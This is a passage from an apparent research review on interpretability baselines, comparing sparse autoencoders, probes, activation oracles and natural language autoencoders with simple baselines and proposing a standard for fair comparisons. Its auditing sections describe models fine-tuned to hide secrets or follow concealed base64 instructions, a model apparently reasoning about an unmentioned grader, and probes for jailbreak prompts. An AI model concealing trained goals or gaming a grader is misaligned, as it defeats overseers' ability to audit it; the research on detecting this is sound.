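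A model can explain its first answer, but a rule can only be fitted after the model has given some answers. Testing rules fitted to 1, 10, 100 and 500 past answers would show how many a rule needs to predict the model's answers as well as its explanations do.

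## Auditing and steering against prompts, probes and chat-only agents

Practical uses of interpretability include predicting a model's answers, detecting a concept in text, steering what a model writes, and finding out what training has taught a model to hide. These tasks are a harder test than label quality because researchers know the right answer in advance and can attempt the same task with a plain prompt, a simple classifier or a conversation with the model.

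### Detecting and steering concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared more than a dozen methods on two Gemma 2 chat models in *AxBench*. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features and had GPT-4o mini write passages that express them. The detection test measures how well a method distinguishes these passages from ones without the concept. To make the test harder, some of the negative passages use a related word in a different sense.

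Difference-in-means is the simplest of the methods that read activations. It takes 72 passages with the concept and 72 without, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

w = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

The dot product of w with a new activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w to the model's activations steers the model toward the concept.

In the steering test, the model follows ordinary instructions while each method tries to bring in the concept. A judge model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them gives 0 overall. These are averages over the four layers:

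| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The bag-of-words method counts the words in a passage and does not use activations. Its baseline share against difference-in-means is 0.94. Wu and colleagues point out that it exploits statistical patterns in text written by language models, so the detection test may be easier than one on natural text.

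The SAE's low detection score comes mostly from poor labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training passages to pick the feature that best separated the two groups, the SAE closed 90% of its gap to difference-in-means. The concepts came from the features' own labels, so an accurately labeled feature should have done well without this selection step. Even with it, the SAE only matched counting words.

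In steering, prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE, although the SAE was tuned more. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for the SAE, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others. Prompting got one prompt written by a language model and one attempt per instruction. Their own method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction for both detection and steering, and it scored highest of the methods that steer along one direction. Good detection did not guarantee good steering, since the linear probe came second in detection but scored below the SAE in steering.

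### A partial rebuttal

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on Neuronpedia's labels. They labeled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. A feature was labeled "baseball", for example, if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom active in other posts. They then dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.

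For several forums, features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored around 0.6 on that model and the SAEs scored below 0.2. Prompting still did better. The result also held on a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop their method.

Part of the gain probably comes from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new concepts but took LoRA's score from AxBench, so LoRA might have scored higher on the new concepts too. They also kept only the best matches, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list. Their experiment shows that some SAE features steer well, but someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept may not find a feature for it.

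Another cause Jørgensen and Hansen suggest is that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but in the original paper Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did have more data for that choice, with 20 responses at each strength.

Jørgensen and Hansen also note that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since the model was trained to follow instructions. This matters if the aim is to learn whether a feature causes what its label describes, but not if someone only wants text about baseball. Their features came close to prompting on the rating for the concept alone, which is good evidence that the labels were right.

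### Classifiers built on SAE features

Steering may be a poor use for SAEs, but clean, meaningful features should help a classifier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions fitted to the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, trained on the raw activations with ten settings tried for each.

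They measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together, and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when SAE probes were included, and the average test score fell slightly.

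Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabeled, but found no average improvement in any of these conditions. SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature's AUC for recognizing the phrase "living room" fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 after translation into French.

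One advantage did appear at first. The probes had been reading only the last token of each text. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probes each feature's maximum over all tokens, the share of tasks on which they beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines were still reading one token. The researchers then added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = Σ aₜ(xₜ · v), with weights aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

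Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and the probe learns the vectors q and v. With this baseline included, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent wins had depended on using more of the text than the competing probes did.

SAEs also seemed to be better at finding faults in datasets. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the most useful SAE feature responded to punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a period. They later found the same clue by checking where the logistic regression was most active on ordinary text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) say they were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they looked hard for a strong baseline.

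The SAEs still had some advantages. Another feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and it was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had mislabeled. Kantamneni and Engels also found SAEs much quicker to use for this kind of investigation, because Neuronpedia already lists what each feature responds to.

A reader of their post objected that all the main experiments used one layer, which the researchers had chosen because the baselines did best there. An SAE might have a clean feature for a concept at another layer, while a probe can combine weak signals of the concept at any layer. Someone conceded in reply that this favors the baselines somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. The same reader pointed out that the test provides little evidence about using SAEs to find things nobody thought to look for.

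### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose one task with practical value, recognizing when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals), and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. They expected SAE features to transfer better because a linear probe can more easily fit accidental patterns.

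The linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE also seemed to discard relevant information, because a linear probe trained on its reconstructed activations had an AUC 0.048 lower on the new prompts.

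Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAE. Early on, they noticed from an SAE feature for question marks that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They fixed this and similar differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from data that the SAE had helped them correct. The team still moved most of its effort away from SAE research, citing this result and those of Wu's and Kantamneni's groups.

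### Auditing models with known secrets

In an auditing test, an investigator has to find out what a model has learned to do or conceal. Researchers create the model by fine-tuning an ordinary one, so they know the answer. Talking to the model is the obvious baseline. The result depends on how the researchers fine-tuned the model, because some fine-tuning methods leave traces in its activations that make the secret unusually easy to read.

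Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models. Most had learned false facts, such as bad rules for baking cakes. Others had learned to give harmful advice, to love cats or to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

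δ = mean(h_tuned − h_original)

They used Patchscopes to turn δ into words. They also added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered 20 everyday prompts. With δ added, the cake model answered a request for a joke with a baking method.

An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send up to five prompts to both the fine-tuned and original models. A chat-only agent received normal answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 of its own. A grader scored their conclusions from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject of the fine-tuning, and a score of 4 or more required details.

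| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With a floor of 0, the chat-only agent's baseline share is 0.43 for the broad subject and 0.03 for details, even though it had ten times as many prompts. This result is one of the clearest wins for a method that reads activations. However, the chat-only agent did well on the Taboo models, because their replies openly reveal that they are playing the game.

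#### Why the secrets were easy to read

Minder and colleagues present the result mainly as a warning about such test models. A model's fine-tuning texts all concern one subject, so the model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time, even when processing an unrelated web page. When the researchers removed the direction δ from the activations, three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

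Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. One ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts already made a large difference, and no agent averaged above grade 2 when the amounts were equal. In some cases the mixture also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, so there was less for the agents to find. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. We can therefore infer little from the 91% success rate about finding a goal that a model picked up during broad training.

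### Activation oracles and secret-keeping models

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on models with less obvious traces, using three secret-keeping tests that Cywiński and colleagues had built. In the first, the auditor has to name the secret word of a Taboo model. In the second, a model has learned to assume that the user is a man, or a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. For these two tests, 90% of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat. In the third, the model follows hidden instructions encoded in base64, and the auditor has to work out what they are.

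On all three tests, the oracles beat every earlier method that uses activations. They scored 21% on Taboo, where the best earlier method scored 4%, and 59% on hidden instructions, where the best scored 52%. With a floor of 0, the baseline share is the earlier method's score divided by the oracles' score, which gives 0.19 for Taboo and 0.88 for hidden instructions. There were 20 Taboo models, so if their words all differ, always guessing the same word from the list would score 5%. The oracles clearly beat that score, but none of the earlier methods did.

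Methods that use only the model's outputs were stronger competitors. The best one started a user's message with words like "The secret is" and had the model finish it. The oracles beat these methods on the first two tests but lost on the third, where prompting can get the model to reveal its instructions, as Karvonen and colleagues explain. They also write that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. But anyone can decode base64, so a decoder would be a worthwhile baseline for the third test if an auditor may see the full prompt.

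The baselines in this comparison were carefully developed. Karvonen and colleagues used the published scores of Cywiński and colleagues, who had tuned a procedure of up to four steps by hand for each test. For the oracles, the researchers used whichever of two hand-written questions worked better on separate prompts. Oracles are simple to use once trained.

A fourth test used six models that had learned to give bad advice. Ordinary chat made up half of their fine-tuning data. The oracles only matched Minder and colleagues' method, but the abstract includes this tie among three tests on which oracles are "the best method". Most of the six models hardly misbehaved outside their narrow subject, so a higher score may have been impossible.

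The secrets in all these tests are fixed habits or explicit instructions, which may be easier to detect than a brief thought. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* cites the oracles' failures on a model's ordinary reasoning as evidence against using the released versions as general safety tools, but considers the limitations fixable.

### Natural language autoencoders as auditing tools

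Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's response mentioned. Nobody can score such findings, because the model's true reasoning is unknown. In Anthropic's own controlled test, agents with an NLA did better than agents without one, but the result doesn't show which auditing skills an NLA improves.

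In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing measured several skills separately on Qwen3-8B, with no secret fine-tuned into it. One group of tests covers facts that a model may pick up from a text but can't state well when asked: a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. As a baseline, Qwen read the text and answered 32 phrasings of the question. For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions instead of the text.

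This is a real improvement over a text-only baseline, and the comparison was fairly careful. But Qwen read the text once, whereas the NLA supplied between 32 and 64 descriptions of it. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, was much more accurate from the text alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add. A small classifier trained on labeled texts would be another useful baseline, since word choice alone can reveal a writer's first language or century.

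NLAs had more trouble with questions about why a model acted as it did. In one test, Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If it gets the last question wrong, a judge reads the NLA's description and estimates whether the mark caused the error. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than a transcript-only baseline at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

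### When longer training makes an auditor worse

Bazzani and Mossing also tracked the scores during training, averaged over 12 runs. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at naming the secret words of Taboo models and at noticing concepts the researchers had injected. But they got worse at identifying the period of a book, even as they rebuilt activations more accurately.

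Scores also fell on a math test in which Qwen has to answer a problem immediately and the NLA's description should mention a plausible way of solving it. This test needs a text-only baseline, because a language model that reads the problem could often name a plausible method without knowing which one Qwen used.

One explanation for the declines is that training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, and descriptions have limited space, so a phrase copied from the page may replace a guess about a book's century. Copying was clearest in an NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its longest verbatim quotation from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Bazzani and Mossing then trained a reconstructor without descriptions, using only the last 12 tokens of the text, which an auditor with the transcript already has. This reconstructor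 explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA, giving a baseline share of 0.80.

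## A proposed baseline standard for interpretability claims

Interpretability has no agreed list of baselines for each kind of claim, so Bazzani and Mossing had to invent the reconstructor that reads only the last 12 tokens. Several groups have recommended parts of such a list. The standard proposed here combines their recommendations with rules that would have prevented particular failures.

Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomized networks, along with measures of how abstract a feature is, which label scores don't capture. Korznikov and colleagues give a four-step protocol for researchers introducing a new kind of SAE. The researcher trains the three partly random autoencoders on the same data with the same settings, then scores them on every metric used to argue for the new SAE. The researcher repeats this with several random seeds where possible and judges each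 metric separately instead of giving an overall pass or fail.

For simulatability tests, Poché and colleagues recommend:

- test items that include many of the model's errors
- a baseline that only leaks what the labels mean
- several simulators, with separate results for each
- enough seeds for stable estimates, with effect sizes and significance tests
- tasks that a simulator can't solve from general knowledge

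### Baselines for each kind of claim

Each of these lists covers one kind of method. The table below extends the idea to the six kinds of claim that researchers make most often.

| Claim about | Minimum baselines | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| A feature label | Token lookup table; TF-IDF label; the same pipeline on a random network | Label of a random other feature |
| A trained explainer | Tuned nearest-neighbour lookup; a different model trained as the explainer | Explanation of a random other item |
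| A verbalizer | Text-only model; text-only model given text rebuilt from the activation; verbalizer without an activation; verbalizer with another text's activation | Most common answer |
| Introspection | Probe that sees only the input; outside observer with the same information | Most common answer |
| A self-explanation | Predictor without the explanation; explanation that only leaks the labels' meanings | Guessing, or repeating the model's first answer if that scores higher |
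| An auditing tool | Chat-only agent with an equal budget | Most common secret |

The wording of a claim determines which baselines it needs. A claim that a label predicts when a feature is active needs the token table and the TF-IDF label as baselines. If the claim is also that the model learned the feature, it needs the random network as well.

Verbalizers need four baselines because a correct answer can come from four places other than the target model's own processing. Suppose a verbalizer reports that a model is about to refuse a request. A text-only model, which should get all the preceding text, might predict the refusal from the request, in which case the activation wasn't needed. If a text-only model can also predict the refusal from text rebuilt from the activation, the verbalizer may be doing text inversion. If the verbalizer gives the same report with no activation, it is answering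 from its own weights or from the wording of the question. If it gives the same report with an activation from a cake recipe, its answer doesn't depend on the activation it received.

The outside observer in an introspection test likewise needs access to everything except the model's internal state. For an auditing tool, an equal budget means the same underlying model, the same number of prompts to the target and about the same amount of computation.

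### Rules for a fair comparison

Every method should get the same number of tuning trials, on items that the final test doesn't include. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues recommend tuning even the simplest methods, including details that are easy to overlook, such as the shrink term and the number of training passes. Li and colleagues compared their trained explainer with a barely tuned lookup, which would break this rule.

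Choosing which data to keep is also a form of tuning. Two of the papers in the larger recommender audit removed more than 80% of their data before the experiments. The equivalent in interpretability is to drop features whose labels score badly and then report an average over the rest. Researchers who filter items should do so before scoring any method and give the reason.

Methods should also get the same number of tries, which Patchscopes and the probe it was compared with did not. Limits on answer length can also distort a comparison, as the 20-token limit did for text-only models, and their effect isn't always predictable. When van der Ben and colleagues limited labels to ten words, simulation and detection scores fell for the larger of their two models but barely changed for the smaller one.

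A result needs a measured floor and, where possible, a ceiling. The floor matters because an edit that changes nothing can score 0.5. The ceiling is the score of the best available answer, such as one from a probe trained on the same activations or a label written by a person. Without a ceiling, a low score such as LIT's zero on PersonaQA-Fantasy could mean either that the method is weak or that the activations don't contain the answer.

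Researchers should score the method and the baselines on the same items, test the differences item by item, and repeat the experiment with several seeds. Korznikov and colleagues used several seeds for probing, editing and reconstruction, but their interpretability scores come from a single run, so it is unclear whether the gap of about 0.03 on that measure would persist. Poché and colleagues had only 20 predictions per seed, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05. They ran 50 seeds and pooled them in groups of five to get 100 predictions at a time.

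#### Items that the baselines fail

An average score can hide a method's contribution if most of the test items are easy, so researchers should also report how the method does on the items that no baseline solves. If a feature label captures context, or a verbalizer uses information beyond the text, the advantage should appear on these items.

Testing a method only on items the baseline failed creates a selection problem. Suppose a baseline has a 60% chance of getting each item right, and luck alone determines which ones it gets. If we rerun it on the items it failed, it will get about 60% of them right. A method with the same ability would also get about 60%, and a paper could report that the method solves most of the problems the baseline can't.

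The remedy is to rerun the baseline on the selected items, with new random samples or new test texts, and compare the method with that second score. The reverse problem arose when Jakkli and colleagues filtered only the oracle's successes.

### How large a gain has to be

Van der Ben and colleagues' experiments can be used to estimate how large a gain must be to count as progress. They scored about 250 features at a time from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. To test how much the choice of passages affects the results, they randomly picked 10 of the 100 passages that most activate a feature, had a model write a label from them, and repeated this five times. They also compared three SAE designs, holding everything else fixed.

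The evaluation used simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity measure from FADE. The draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia according to the main text, and 50% according to an appendix. With either figure, the draw matters far more than the SAE design.

Suppose two papers each report a mean score for a different method, using separate draws. Let s be the standard deviation of a method's mean score between draws, and m the number of draws for each method. At the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to exceed

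g = t · s · √(2/m)

The multiplier t allows for the uncertainty in s, and is 2.78 when s comes from five draws. Applying this to van der Ben and colleagues' mean scores for Pythia gives the following minimum gains:

| Score | Range over five draws | Minimum gain, one draw each | Minimum gain, five draws each | Largest gap between SAE designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.124 to 0.522 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.154 |
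| Detection | 0.611 to 0.629 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Fuzzing | 0.534 to 0.543 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Purity | 0.302 to 0.623 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.020 |

With one draw each, none of the gaps between SAE designs is large enough to count. The gaps in detection and fuzzing are large enough with five draws, but only if we ignore the variation that comes from the choice of features. Different SAEs have different features, and with about 250 from each, that variation alone would require a detection gap of roughly 0.02.

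These thresholds apply to one pipeline and a small model, and five draws give only a rough estimate of s, so other groups should measure s for themselves. Even so, simulation scores vary so much that comparing them between papers is close to meaningless.

Even the same setup can give different results. Four of the Pythia experiments include what seems to be an identical condition, with the same SAE, corpus and explainer model but different random features. The mean simulation scores for this condition were 0.67, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.74.

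#### Why pairing helps

The mean simulation score varies too much between draws for the cause to be independent chance variation in each feature. Within a single draw, scores typically differ between features by 0.2 to 0.35, so with about 240 features, independent variation would move the mean by only about 0.02. Something must be affecting all the features in a draw together.

Apertus provides more evidence of this. Its features are unrelated to Pythia's, yet the two models' mean simulation scores rise and fall almost together.

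| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

The paper doesn't identify the cause. One possibility is that the same random seed picked passages from the same positions in each feature's list. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the evaluation texts rather than the labels.

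Noise that affects everything in a draw cancels out when two methods share that draw. In that case we can take the difference between the methods in each draw, and the minimum gain becomes

g = t · s_d / √m

where s_d is the standard deviation of those differences. If we treat the two rows of the table as two methods, s_d is 0.034 and the minimum gain is about 0.04, a tenth of the 0.42 for unpaired draws. A baseline that uses the same texts, draws and scorer as the method can therefore detect a much smaller improvement at no extra cost.

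Pairing doesn't make results for individual features reliable. Out of 240 features, the ten with the best simulation scores overlapped between draws slightly less than the average of 0.4 features expected by chance. If a report shows readers the best features from a single run, most of them will be there by luck.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose two thresholds. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, meaning that stable differences between features account for at least half the variance in scores, and the overlap between top features should be at least twice what chance predicts. The correlation for redrawn examples was −0.02 for simulation and 0.18 for detection on Pythia, far below 0.5. But this version of the statistic counts a shift shared by all features as noise, so a pipeline can fail the first threshold and still support a paired comparison between two methods.

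Some pipeline changes shift the scores but mostly preserve the ranking of methods. When Poché and colleagues rewrote the prompts for their simulatability test, scores rose significantly for 8 of 10 prompt types, but the old and new rankings correlated at 0.87.

### From raw scores to a verdict

Suppose a team trains a language model to label SAE features from their vectors. They report that it beats a nearest-neighbour lookup by 24 points, and that the model has privileged access to its own features. In their test, a scorer reads the label for each of 400 held-out features and picks which of four sets of texts activates the feature. All numbers here are invented.

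| Method | As reported | On equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Another model trained as the explainer | – | 0.66 |
| Label of a random other feature (floor) | – | 0.27 |
| Labels written from activating texts (ceiling) | – | 0.82 |

The team had let the explainer write three labels per feature and counted a success if any of them worked. With one label, its score falls to 0.70. They had also used the lookup with its default settings. Correcting for vector length and tuning the number of neighbours raises the lookup's score to 0.61. Together, these changes shrink the gap from 24 points to 9.

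The baseline share is

(0.61 − 0.27) / (0.70 − 0.27) = 0.79

The reported scores would have given 0.51 with the same floor.

The next step is to check whether 9 points could be luck. The explainer is right and the lookup wrong on 76 features, and the reverse happens on 40. For paired right-or-wrong results like these, McNemar's test compares the two counts:

z = (76 − 40) / √(76 + 40) = 3.3

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so the gap is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of features. The team also trains the explainer three times, and it beats the lookup by 9, 7 and 10 points. For three runs, the critical t value is 4.30, and the formula for paired differences gives a minimum gain of 3.8 points, well below the average lead of 8.7.

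The lookup failed on 156 features, and the explainer labeled 76 of them (49%) correctly. To correct for selection, the team scored both methods' labels for these features again on fresh texts. The explainer got 78 right and the lookup got 50. Either many of the lookup's original failures were due to an unlucky choice of texts, or its new successes were lucky guesses among four options. The explainer still has a clear lead on these features, where copying a label works worst.

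The claim about privileged access has weaker support. The explainer beats the other model on 50 features and loses to it on 34, which isn't a significant difference (z = 1.7). Even a significant lead could come from the target's vectors being in a more familiar format.

In the paper's abstract, the team could fairly claim that the explainer scores 9 points higher than a tuned lookup at labeling new features, with a baseline share of 0.79. They shouldn't mention privileged access there. They can add that the explainer covers 78% of the distance from the floor to labels written from activating texts, which matters to anyone deciding whether to replace the slower pipeline.

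### What other fields have tried

Recommender and retrieval researchers have tried several ways of getting people to follow rules like these, with limited evidence of success.

Conferences have encouraged authors to share code. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues saw sharing become more common between 2015 and 2018, possibly because some reviewers gave credit for reproducibility. But they found no paper that released code for its baselines unless that code was already public. Most of the faults were in the baselines, so readers lacked the code they most needed. The share of papers that auditors could run hardly changed between 2019 and 2025.

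Reproducibility tracks give replications a place to be published, which matters because reviewers accept them at a much lower rate than papers with new methods, as Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note. The track at RecSys has improved documentation more than it has changed methods. Replications in a track also appear years after the original papers, when later work may already have copied those papers' baselines.

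Shared benchmarks and libraries save effort and make scores comparable, but they can spread a mistake such as HuggingBench's to everyone who uses them. They also do not guarantee well-tuned baselines, as the history of MovieLens 10M shows.

Contests go further because the organizers withhold the test answers. Participants then can't use the test data to decide when to stop training, a fault the recommender audit found to be common. Contests can also reward work on old methods, as the Netflix Prize did. Critics say that contests encourage small gains on a leaderboard rather than new ideas. A contest also measures only what its organizers decided to score.

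The best evidence that baseline standards work is BERT's result on Robust04, which readers could recognize as real progress because critics had already tuned the baseline. This is a single case with no comparison group, and researchers might have recognized BERT's strength anyway, but it suggests that a shared test is most useful when someone has already worked hard on the baselines.

For interpretability, this would mean a public set of features, activations and questions, with some answers held back. The organizers would publish each tuned baseline's answer to every open item, so that researchers could run paired tests against a new method without rerunning the baselines. They should also accept improved versions of simple baselines as separate entries, because otherwise researchers have little reason to improve them.

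### Objections

Some baselines need information that a method's users won't have. A nearest-neighbour lookup needs thousands of labeled features, and a text-only model needs the transcript. Comparing a verbalizer with a model that has read the conversation may seem unfair if the user has only the activations.

The text-only model is the right comparison for a claim that a verbalizer reads something beyond the text, even if the verbalizer's users don't have the text, because it shows whether the text alone is enough to produce a correct answer. If a paper instead claims that the verbalizer is useful to people without the text, a tie with the text-only model would be a success, but the paper should state that claim and test the method in that setting. Someone auditing a language model who can record its activations can usually record its text as well. Labels are more likely to be scarce, and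 testing the lookup with 1% or 10% of them would show how much the trained explainer gains when they are.

Another reasonable objection is that a method can be worth having even if it only matches a baseline, because it may be faster, need less compute or be easier to use. Kantamneni and Engels found SAEs quick to use for exploring data, even though other classifiers were as accurate. The standard doesn't count against such a method, provided its creators report the time and compute it needs and don't present a tie as evidence that it reads a model's internal state. More often, though, the trivial baseline needs less compute, and then a tie is a reason to use the baseline.

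Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee usefulness. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite several studies in which recommenders with better test scores did not seem better to their users. A team that claims its explanations help people will have to test that claim in user studies.

The most serious objection is that the standard requires too much computing time for small groups. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor (an Nvidia A100) to train each autoencoder. Their three baselines therefore take about 36 hours, or 108 with three seeds, before labeling begins. Poché and colleagues used 590 hours on newer processors for their project. A university group could run the baselines for its main result but not for every variant it tries.

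Most of the other baselines need little compute. Token tables, TF-IDF labels and lookups need no training beyond a few tuning runs, and removing or swapping the activation uses the same verbalizer. Van der Ben and colleagues' five redraws for Pythia took about 6,000 language model calls and six hours, without a GPU.

Small groups can start with these baselines, which need little compute. If a verbalizer does just as well with no activation, the claim that it reads activations has failed on that test, and the group doesn't need to run the rest. A group without the compute for a random-network baseline can still report that its labels beat a token table, as long as it doesn't claim that the model learned the features. Larger labs could help by releasing autoencoders trained on randomized versions of popular models, since these baselines take the most compute and many groups could reuse them.
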